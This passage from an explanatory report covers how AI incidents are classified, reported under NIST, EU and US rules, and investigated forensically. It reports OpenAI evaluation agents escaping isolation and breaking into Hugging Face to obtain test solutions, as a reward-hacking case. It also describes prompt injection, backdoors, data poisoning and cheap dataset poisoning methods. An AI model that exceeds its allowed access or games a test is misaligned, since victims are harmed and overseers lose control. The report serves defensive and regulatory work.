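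Someone can act without authority and mean no harm, such as an employee who changes the threshold without permission to improve the filter. An authorised engineer who sabotages the filter is a harder case, although permission to edit a threshold presumably doesn't extend to deliberate damage. Accidents by authorised staff seem to fall outside the JCDC wording altogether. Cloudflare's engineers were allowed to make the change to database permissions that led to the outage of November 2025, so that outage was an adverse event but probably not an incident in this sense, even though customers lost service.

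The phrase is also harder to apply to what people send to a system than to what they change inside it. Anyone may press "not spam", so each of the 1,800 false reports in the earlier mass-mailing example was permitted on its own. To call the reports unauthorised, the mail provider would have to point to something else, such as terms of service that forbid fake accounts. Federal law covers breaches of acceptable-use policies expressly, but the JCDC wording that Raunak and Cihon quote doesn't. They still list data poisoning as an example of an incident under that wording, so NIST evidently reads it broadly.

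### Two categories for AI

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan assigned NIST to include AI in incident response standards. At a NIST workshop on this on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories.

| | AI under attack | AI-induced incident |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI system | Object of the incident | Subject of the incident |
| Working definition | The JCDC definition | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm, without a compromise of its security |
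| Examples | Prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), data poisoning, model theft, recovering training data from a model, tampering by way of suppliers, break-ins to the machines that run AI | Misuse: help with a bioweapon, hacking campaigns run through a provider's accounts. Malfunction: invented facts, sycophancy, exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task, failures in critical infrastructure |
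| Planned guidance | Updates to cybersecurity practice | Recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety |

An event's category depends on whether somebody compromised the AI system, not on intent. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack acts deliberately, but the chatbot's security is intact, so the event is AI-induced. An operator may not know whether the system was compromised when the harm appears. If a customer-service assistant starts giving out dangerous advice, the cause could be a bad update or a hidden instruction in a document it retrieved.

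The thresholds also differ, since an attack counts when it imminently threatens a system but a malfunction counts only once it has caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split among official and independent definitions, only some of which include harm that nearly happened. They add that mature high-risk fields track near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

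Applied to cases from earlier sections, the proposal leaves a good many behaviour changes outside both categories.

| Case | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False "not spam" reports sent to Gmail | AI under attack | Data poisoning |
| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update | AI-induced, if it harmed someone | Sycophancy is one of NIST's examples of malfunction |
| Anthropic's compiler bug | AI-induced, if it harmed someone | A fault, with no compromise of security |
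| Users who tire of a newsletter | Neither | Drift, with no compromise and little harm |

### What has changed since May

NIST has kept the division but added a third term. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision. The practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not the actions affect anyone outside. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's current term for AI.

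A cybersecurity incident targets a system, whereas a control incident comes from the AI system. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers without being directed to. But a control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include moving machinery and making payments without authorisation.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent misbehaves because of prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, the agencies treat the action as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets this as a test of whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. To apply it, an investigator has to rule out an attacker, which is difficult when a poisoned model behaves normally until it encounters a hidden pattern. Many findings of "uninstructed"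 will therefore be provisional, because they rest on a search that found no sign of outside direction.

The October practices also define a near miss as an occurrence that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. This partly fills the gap the May proposal left for malfunctions that haven't yet caused harm, but only for agents.

On 2 November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop and plans to update SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. "May cause" is broader than the May definition, which required actual harm. The plan sets no deadlines, and for now an operator with a malfunctioning model has a working definition from a set of slides but no finished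 NIST guide.

### Where an anomaly should go

NIST is also writing guidance on applying its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, goes through the framework's outcomes one by one, including those for detecting and responding to adverse events. It sets priorities for each outcome in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. The draft supplements existing frameworks, so an odd output from a model goes through the same analysis as any other adverse event and becomes an incident if it meets the organisation's criteria. Because the draft deals with cybersecurity risk, it is less useful to a team whose anomaly turns out to be a fault.

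In May 2026 a NIST manager said she expected the next draft that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In mid-November NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

Practitioners had told NIST about their difficulties well before this, at three workshops in April and May 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, draws on those workshops, which included participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The team also collected 87 papers, starting with 23 and following their references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme.

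Rao and colleagues derived six kinds of monitoring from this material. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and they list drift among its difficulties. Security monitoring measures where a system is open to attack and misuse. The other four cover infrastructure, human factors, compliance and large-scale impacts. They meant the categories to be largely separate but acknowledge some overlap. A poisoned spam filter, for example, concerns both functionality and security. The people who monitor functionality would see the first symptom, a loss of accuracy, but the evidence of an attack may be in account records that only the security team can read.

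Workshop participants didn't know what to do at that point. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" and added that the answer was still unclear. Another didn't know what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. Others described a need for thresholds that would trigger a review, and difficulty collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. These few anonymous remarks can't show how common the problems were, and the workshops took place a year before NIST proposed its categories. But the proposal only names the categories and doesn't specify whom an engineer should contact when the category is unknown.

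The October practices describe where developers of advanced agents should send reports. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers may be legally required to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but they share information about control incidents with NIST and the NSA voluntarily. A developer that can't yet tell which kind of incident it has doesn't know which route applies.

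### One breach, two classifications

In July 2026, somebody broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later set out its findings in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The attack took place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, and moved to contain them |
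| 26 August | OpenAI published its report |

Hugging Face had enough evidence to call this a security incident before anyone knew who was responsible. An outsider had entered its systems without permission, which meets the legal definition whether the outsider was a criminal group, a government or a piece of software. Finding the outsider would still help to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI's position was the reverse. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had no incident of its own to classify until it connected them to the intrusion. The event then fitted NIST's description of a malfunction, because an AI system had caused harm and no outside attacker had compromised it. It also fits the later definition of a control incident, provided that nobody had directed the agents to target Hugging Face. Telling them to solve hacking problems inside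 a test doesn't count as directing them to break into a real company.

Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic news summary, relays an MIT Technology Review account in which the agents were trying to get solutions to problems they couldn't solve. According to the same account, OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. The agents' aim doesn't change the classification, because they were trying to get a better test result and the account involves no outside attacker.

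The attribution to OpenAI's agents is more credible than xAI's explanation for Grok's behaviour, because OpenAI was accepting responsibility rather than blaming an unauthorised person.

The categories still don't fit perfectly. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, and the legal definition includes violations of an organisation's own security policies, so OpenAI arguably had a cybersecurity incident as well as a malfunction. At Hugging Face, the AI was on the attacker's side. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the definition NIST shares with the JCDC playbook fits an AI system that is a victim or target, and asks what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI. Much of the victim's response is the same as after any other break-in.

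In this case the victim spoke up within three days of the attack's end, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. Other victims may wait much longer to learn what happened, because the developer has to notice what its agents did and then tell them. Better monitoring shortens only the first step. In an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims exposed. The October practices do call for developers to coordinate with affected parties and open channels for outsiders to report incidents, but they are voluntary.

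### Separate teams or one process

NIST argues for keeping the categories apart because each kind of incident requires a different response. Hugging Face had to secure its systems against another intrusion, while OpenAI had to strengthen its controls and examine what its training had rewarded. The people needed also differ. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services pointed out at the May workshop that recovery depends on machine-learning engineers who may never have taken part in an incident response (abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026). NIST ran separate sessions and discussion groups for attacks and for misuse and malfunction, and it plans separate guidance. Recording both kinds together would also make it harder to learn how often each occurs.

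The opposing argument is that responders can't choose between two processes until they know the cause. At the workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, presented a guidebook that treats intentional and unintentional AI incidents together. The guidebook warns that finding the cause can take weeks, and advises operators to write a short-term containment plan for that period before they deploy any AI system. An expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, made a related objection to the October definition, Lebanon24 reports. The expert said that an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident occurs, but that the investigator does have its identity, its permissions and a log of what it did. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in emphasising identity and permissions, but the point about timing still holds.

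Speakers at the workshop also disagreed about how much of the existing process would survive. Saul described AI incidents as the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new ways of failing. James Perry of CrowdStrike, a security company, argued that responders face a fundamentally new challenge because AI systems are short-lived, complex and often keep no logs. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which secures AI agents, thought the usual cycle still applied but broke down at four points:

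- Detection: the signs of trouble may be in the model's reasoning, where ordinary monitors don't look.
- Containment: cutting off one part of a network doesn't stop an agent that has permission to use many services, so responders have to restrict the permissions.
- Recovery: the operator has to document its decisions as well as repair the software.
- Forensics: nobody can reproduce the event later without having saved the necessary conditions beforehand.

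These problems can arise with or without an attacker. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop report also finds that incidents can be hard to reproduce, because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions.

This favours investigating together at first and splitting into separate teams once the cause is clearer. An operator can save the logs, prompts and model files, restrict the system's permissions and stop automatic retraining without knowing whether it faces a fault or an attack. Rolling back is often the quickest fix for a regression, but it is riskier because, if an intruder altered the model, a rollback may overwrite the altered file before anyone has examined it. Copying the file first avoids this problem and takes little effort.

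Operators could also record the category as provisional. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying AI incidents, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". An engineer using such labels could send an unexplained drop in accuracy to the security team as a potential attack without first proving it was one, and either team could change the label later.

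Treating every anomaly as a potential attack, however, means keeping more sensitive data. MeriTalk reports that participants at the May workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Most of the provider problems in the previous section were ordinary faults, so a company that preserved everything each time would mostly be storing its customers' conversations to investigate attacks that hadn't happened. It could limit this by keeping the full records for a short, fixed period and extending that period only if the investigation finds signs of unauthorised access.

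## What reporting laws require before the cause is known

An operator that has marked an anomaly as a potential attack may already have a legal deadline for reporting it. Some laws require a first report within 24 hours, but Anthropic needed weeks to trace its bugs in 2025. Lawmakers therefore had to decide how certain a company must be before it reports, and what it must be certain about.

Two causal links matter:

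fault, drift or attacker → change in the system's behaviour → harm to people

Cybersecurity laws are mainly about the first link, because they protect systems from whatever might compromise them, while the EU's AI Act is about the second. A company can be sure of either link without knowing anything about the other.

### Suspicion under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires operators of important services, such as energy, health care and cloud computing, to report every "significant" incident (Article 23). An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to other people. Significance depends on the consequences, so a fault can qualify as well as an attack.

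The operator then reports in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning. Where applicable, this indicates whether the operator suspects unlawful or malicious acts.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical signs of a break-in that it has found.
3. Within a month of the second report, it sends a final report with the threat or root cause that "is likely to have triggered" the incident. If the incident is still going on, a progress report takes its place for the time being.

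Even the final report only has to give a likely cause. The early warning can be very short because the *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* limits it to what the authority needs to know and what the operator needs in order to ask for help.

It is less clear whether bad answers count as an incident. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. That definition hardly covers a chatbot whose advice gets worse because its users have started asking about new subjects. The case for calling it an incident is stronger if the operator has to switch the chatbot off, because the service is then unavailable.

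### Reliable evidence under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms, more than a year before most of its other rules. The duties also apply to products already on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists two things that manufacturers must report. One is a vulnerability that "reliable evidence" shows a malicious actor has exploited. The other is an incident with a severe impact on the product's security. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, that includes an incident that could harm the product's ability to protect its data or functions, even if it hasn't yet done so. Neither duty covers routine bugs.

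An unexplained drop in accuracy can't meet the first test, because the manufacturer would need evidence that someone malicious had exploited a weakness. It could meet the second test without an attacker, but only if it affects security.

A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, both counted from when it becomes aware. Under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act new implementation guidance*. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the information may come from a customer's complaint or a news report. A manufacturer that assesses a complaint slowly therefore delays the start of its own deadlines. ENISA's reporting platform doesn't yet provide a check on this delay for exploited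 vulnerabilities, because it opened without a field for when the manufacturer became aware, cyberresilienceact.eu reports. Manufacturers have to use their own records to prove when they became aware.

Many AI services are outside this law because, under the Commission's guidance (summarised in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*), software that runs on the provider's computers and that customers only access is not a covered product. A spam filter installed on a company's own mail server would be covered, but the same filter offered only as a website generally wouldn't be.

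### A different link under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment.

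The provider must report the incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, even if it does not yet know why the system failed. If a credit model wrongly rejects every applicant from one ethnic group, the link between the model and the harm may be clear within an hour, but it could take weeks to find out whether the cause was a broken data feed or a poisoned training set.

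*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also sets maximum reporting times, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The usual limit is 15 days. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

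Article 73 also requires the provider, while investigating, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule probably doesn't apply to replaying stored inputs on a copy, but it could well apply to removing lines from the live system prompt to see what changes.

### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed much of the AI Act but not Article 73 itself. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. Only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply later, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

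But Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems. The most natural reading is that the reporting duty is formally in force but covers nobody until December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) doesn't mention Article 73 when it explains the delay, so this is an inference from how the two provisions fit together. Product models already on the market before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A major update could therefore bring a system under the reporting duty and also cause the first incident its provider has to report.

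The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but it published only a draft that September. The final version had not appeared by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### General-purpose models and the American laws

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet it. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, if they find or reasonably suspect that their model led to serious harm. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights to an outside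 computer. They don't have to report a loss of quality that has none of these consequences.

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
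- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can be reportable before anyone is harmed. An unexplained loss of control that injures nobody isn't enough to require a report, and an unexplained loss of quality isn't on the list. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably would not have been reportable unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI and raised catastrophic risk.

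New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report, while California usually allows 15 days.

| Rule | Trigger | Certainty required | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Severe disruption, loss or damage, actual or possible | A significant incident has occurred; suspicion is enough to mention malice | 24 hours | National response team or authority |
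| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerability | Malicious exploitation | Reliable evidence | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act, incident | Severe effect on the product's security, actual or possible | Reasonable certainty after an initial assessment | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | Causal link to the system, or its reasonable likelihood; suspicion after a death | 15 days, 10 days or 2 days | Market surveillance authority or AI Office |
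| EU code of practice | Serious harm or security breach involving a general-purpose model | Reasonable suspicion that the model led to it | 2 to 15 days | AI Office |
| SB 53 | One of four critical safety incidents | The event fits the definition | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if danger is imminent |
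| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | The event fits the definition | 72 hours | New York State |

### Two days of wrong answers

Suppose an ambulance service in an EU country uses an AI system to rate the urgency of emergency calls. For two days in March 2028, the system rates many urgent calls as routine. On Wednesday at 09:00, the staff notice the pattern, switch the system off and sort calls by hand, which causes long delays. One patient has suffered serious, lasting harm because an ambulance came too late. Nobody knows why the ratings changed.

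In this example, the ambulance service falls under NIS2. A software company built the rating system on another firm's general-purpose model, sells it to the ambulance service and runs it on the company's own servers. The system first went on sale in January 2028 and is high-risk under the AI Act.

The ambulance service should send an early warning by 09:00 on Thursday because the delays are a severe operational disruption. It doesn't need to suspect an attack to report them. It must send a first assessment by 09:00 on Saturday, and a final report with the likely cause a month after sending the assessment.

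The software company has no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, because its customers only access the system remotely. If the ambulance service had installed the software on its own machines, the company would have to assess the problem quickly. Even then, a wrong rating alone would not be reliable evidence of exploitation or show that the product's security had suffered.

The company does have to report under the AI Act. If the call records show a low rating followed by a late ambulance, and doctors think the delay made the patient worse, a causal link is at least reasonably likely. The company must then report to the national market surveillance authority immediately, and no later than 15 days after it or the ambulance service became aware of the incident, or 10 days if the patient dies. The two-day limit could apply if the authorities regard emergency dispatch as critical infrastructure,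 but they would first have to decide that a two-day failure was "irreversible".

The report would go to a different recipient if the software company had also built the underlying model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most such systems, and that the office receives their incident reports. In this example, a separate firm made the model. If that firm has signed the code of practice, it reports to the AI Office only when it finds or reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm. It may not know that anything happened until the software company shares its logs.

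The cause matters much more if the same thing happens in California. If an intruder altered the weights of a frontier model and a patient was injured as a result, the developer has to report a critical safety incident. If a faulty update produced the same ratings and the same injury, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, unless the failure also counts as a loss of control. A developer that hasn't found the cause can't tell whether it has to report.

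In Europe, whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on its severity. If nobody had been hurt and no rights had been infringed, the AI Act would require no report, because it doesn't cover near misses. NIS2 still might, because it also covers incidents that could have caused severe disruption or considerable damage.

### Reporting early or waiting for evidence

Early reports let an authority notice patterns that no single operator could see. If five ambulance services report strange ratings on the same morning and all use the same model, the authority can look for a shared cause, such as a bad update or an attack on the supplier. If a report takes fifteen days to arrive, other customers may keep using a dangerous system in the meantime. Under NIS2, the authority should also respond within 24 hours where possible and, if it suspects a crime, advise the operator on contacting the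 police.

The main objection to wider mandatory reporting is workload. Sidhu and colleagues note that it may burden both companies and authorities, especially if people have to read every report. Suppose a country's operators have 2,000 unexplained anomalies a year, of which 40 are attacks. If they report all of them and each report takes three hours to examine, the authority needs 6,000 hours, and only one report in 50 concerns an attack. If they report only severe cases, and these include a quarter of the attacks and a twentieth of the other anomalies, the authority gets 108 reports, 10 of them about attacks. It then needs only 324 hours, but it doesn't learn about the other 30 attacks. Some of those may be early attempts at something larger. Small harms can also add up across many systems, which is one argument for reporting every incident.

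These invented figures suggest that a severity threshold can keep the number of reports manageable without requiring proof of an attack. NIS2 takes this approach, which seems better for severe cases. Waiting for reliable evidence makes more sense for exploited vulnerabilities, because a manufacturer that reported every suspicious crash would make it hard to spot the few weaknesses that attackers are using.

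Whether a fault report is a distraction also depends on who receives it. A national response team looking for intruders may have little use for a report of a broken data feed. A harmful fault is as relevant as an attack to a market surveillance authority, because its job is to get dangerous products corrected or withdrawn. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the purposes of Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust, none of which depends on finding an attacker.

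Early reports are useful only if the forms allow for uncertainty. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission first asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definitive root cause for the final report. They warn that these open questions can produce uninformative answers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes a more detailed form, with fields for whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor and categories such as human error and intentional misuse. An operator could complete few of these fields on the first day of an incident without guessing.

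NIS2's early warning has a similar but smaller gap. If the ambulance service reports no suspicion of malicious acts, the authority can't tell whether the service has checked the access logs and found nothing or hasn't checked them yet. A third option on the form, "not yet examined", would make the difference clear.

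## Weighing the evidence that a change is an attack

After sending its first report, an operator still has to find out whether anyone attacked the system. Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins have established procedures for this, but those procedures cover model weights, prompts and retrieved documents in little detail.

### A forensic process for AI systems

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, proposed a process in August that covers this kind of evidence. By AI forensics they mean investigating an AI system after an incident, carefully enough for the findings to withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator. The work has four stages:

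1. Collection: gather the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.
2. Preservation: copy it, hash the copies and record who handled them.
3. Analysis: reconstruct what happened and link it to a likely cause.
4. Reporting: state the findings, how confident the investigator is, and what nobody could check.

The contents of a processor's memory can vanish between one request and the next, and the full text that the model received can disappear almost as quickly. Logs and retrieved documents last longer but keep changing. Weights and training data are the most stable and often explain the most, but usually only the provider has them. The firm that first notices the harm therefore often can't get the best evidence of its cause, and it can recover the short-lived evidence only if logging was already on. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems,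 but not before December 2027.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven possible causes to consider in the analysis stage: data poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection, poisoned retrieval sources, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), model drift, and tampering through suppliers. They add a null hypothesis that the model worked as built and still produced a harmful answer, which keeps an investigator from assuming that every incident has an attacker. But six of the seven causes are attacks, and the list has no entry for an ordinary fault or regression, such as Anthropic's compiler bug.

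An investigator's access limits what they can establish. In the paper's worked example, a financial firm uses another company's AI assistant, which can look up documents and carry out transactions. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate.

| Access | Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
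|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The model's provider | Weights, training data and settings | The behaviour is linked to poisoned training examples | High |
| Partial ("grey-box") | The financial firm | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents, records of tool use | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Outside only ("black-box") | A regulator | Transcripts and reported version numbers | The harmful advice was systematic, but could come from the model or from its inputs | Low |

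By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an answer and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The signed hardware statements described earlier would provide part of that link.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented this incident and chose its cause, so the example illustrates the method without testing it. They call the workflow a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations. The provider's high confidence also fits poorly with their warning that internal techniques are indicators, not automatic proof of a cause. The provider relies on training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an answer. In large models, these estimates are often approximate, sensitive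 to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. Even a perfect estimate would show only which examples taught the model to recommend the product. The provider would still need to know where those examples came from to tell planted ones from advertisements collected by accident.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A bad update can make a spam filter miss twice as much spam overnight, so a sudden drop in accuracy does little to separate an attack from an accident. CPO Magazine reports a rule of thumb from official guidance on AI data security that drift lowers accuracy slowly while poisoning causes sharp spikes. The rule leaves out faults such as bad updates. Drift can also be sudden, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the same guidance, which adds that attackers can exploit drift.

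Change logs show what the operator altered and when. A change made just before the system's behaviour shifted is an obvious possible cause, but a busy operator will often find one by coincidence. If engineers make 20 changes a day at random times, there is a 57% chance that at least one falls in any given hour. An empty log is also ambiguous, because the cause may lie outside the system or someone may have made a change without logging it.

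File hashes can reveal changes that the log missed, because a changed model file will have a different hash from the approved version. A digital signature also shows that someone with the signing key approved the file, though that person may have stolen the key. The guidance behind the rule of thumb, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published with American, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends both for training data. It gives the example of large public datasets that are lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the content there, and poisoning a dataset this way often costs about $1,000 and in one case as little as $60. A hash recorded when the curator compiled the list exposes the swap, but it can't show whether the new owner is an attacker or bought the address for a legitimate reason.

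A hash also can reveal only changes made after someone computed it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made and have them included before other editors notice. The published copy would still match its hash. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

Investigators need provenance to deal with data that was bad from the start. The guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger. The mail provider could use it to trace suspicious training messages to the upload that brought them in. If they all arrived in one batch from a new contributor, that contributor deserves a closer look, but may have passed on somebody else's bad data.

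Replaying the new mail on a frozen build, a copy of the whole system saved before the drop, helps to show whether the system or the mail has changed. But if an attacker planted a backdoor before the operator saved the copy, the frozen and current filters would both fail on the attacker's messages, and the result would look like ordinary drift.

A failure that depends on a trigger is more specific evidence of an attack. Suppose engineers notice that most of the spam a filter missed has the same reference number in the footer. They can delete the number from 100 missed messages and run the filter again, then add it to 100 messages that the filter had caught. If the filter catches the spam only when the number is absent, the number causes the failure. This could still be an accident, since the filter may have learned the number from a genuine newsletter, or a parsing bug may discard any message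 that contains it. A meaningless string that appeared in the training data shortly before the failures began is harder to explain as an accident.

Activity concentrated in a few accounts needs to be compared with normal use. If ten accounts sent 70% of last week's "not spam" reports and the ten busiest usually send 1%, someone may be manipulating the spam filter. However, one large customer with an automatic sorting rule could produce the same figures. A wide spread of reports doesn't rule out an attack, since attackers can use many accounts.

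Access logs come closest to showing who acted, because they record which account did what, when and from where, but they don't show who was using the account. They may also be incomplete. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), notes that attackers may try to cover their tracks and that an insider could disable logging. A gap in the logs is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the more often the logging system fails by itself, the weaker that evidence is.

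### Playbooks that end at "no"

Security teams often write their procedures as playbooks, step-by-step workflows that software can partly run. The Coalition for Secure AI, an open project hosted by the standards body OASIS, includes six sample playbooks in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework classifies drift as a type of AI incident and advises operators to keep a playbook for it, but all six samples deal with attacks.

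The playbook for poisoned training data has two working steps. Software scans the data for shifts in distribution and odd labels, and treats any item that scores above 0.85 as anomalous. A person then compares the results with known poisoning patterns and judges how likely poisoning is. The score measures only how unusual an item is, so it could be high for a legitimate new kind of mail and low for a correctly labelled message with a small hidden pattern. Finding the cause therefore depends almost entirely on the person.

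The playbook for prompt injection scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known attack templates. If it finds one, the next step depends on where:

- In user input: suspend the session and have a person review it.
- In a retrieved document: filter or remove the document.
- In the agent's settings: switch the agent off.

In each case the workflow then alerts the security team. If the scan finds nothing, the workflow ends. The playbooks for injected memories and for poisoned tags on retrieved items also end if their checks find nothing. None of them passes the anomaly to someone who could look for a fault or drift, so an engineer whose assistant still gives strange answers has no next step to follow.

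False alarms cause the opposite problem. In the memory playbook, the operator quarantines the session as soon as an entry looks suspicious, and an analyst then examines the entry to confirm that it is malicious. The workflow has no branch for entries the analyst decides are harmless, so the next steps are always to delete or relabel the entry and log a memory injection incident. An operator that used this log to estimate how often it is attacked would get too high a figure.

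These are samples for operators to adapt, and both gaps are easy to close. Every "no" could lead to a search for faults, and every review could have "not malicious" as a possible result. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consider AI playbooks in general unfinished. They write that there is no clear way to detect, attribute and repair some AI-specific incidents, including attacks on a model's integrity, and that operators should test playbooks in exercises before adopting them widely. Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

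### Adding up the evidence

No single clue settles the case of the spam filter, but several together might. Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine them. It is easiest to use with odds, which here means the probability of an attack divided by the probability of an innocent cause. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | innocent cause)

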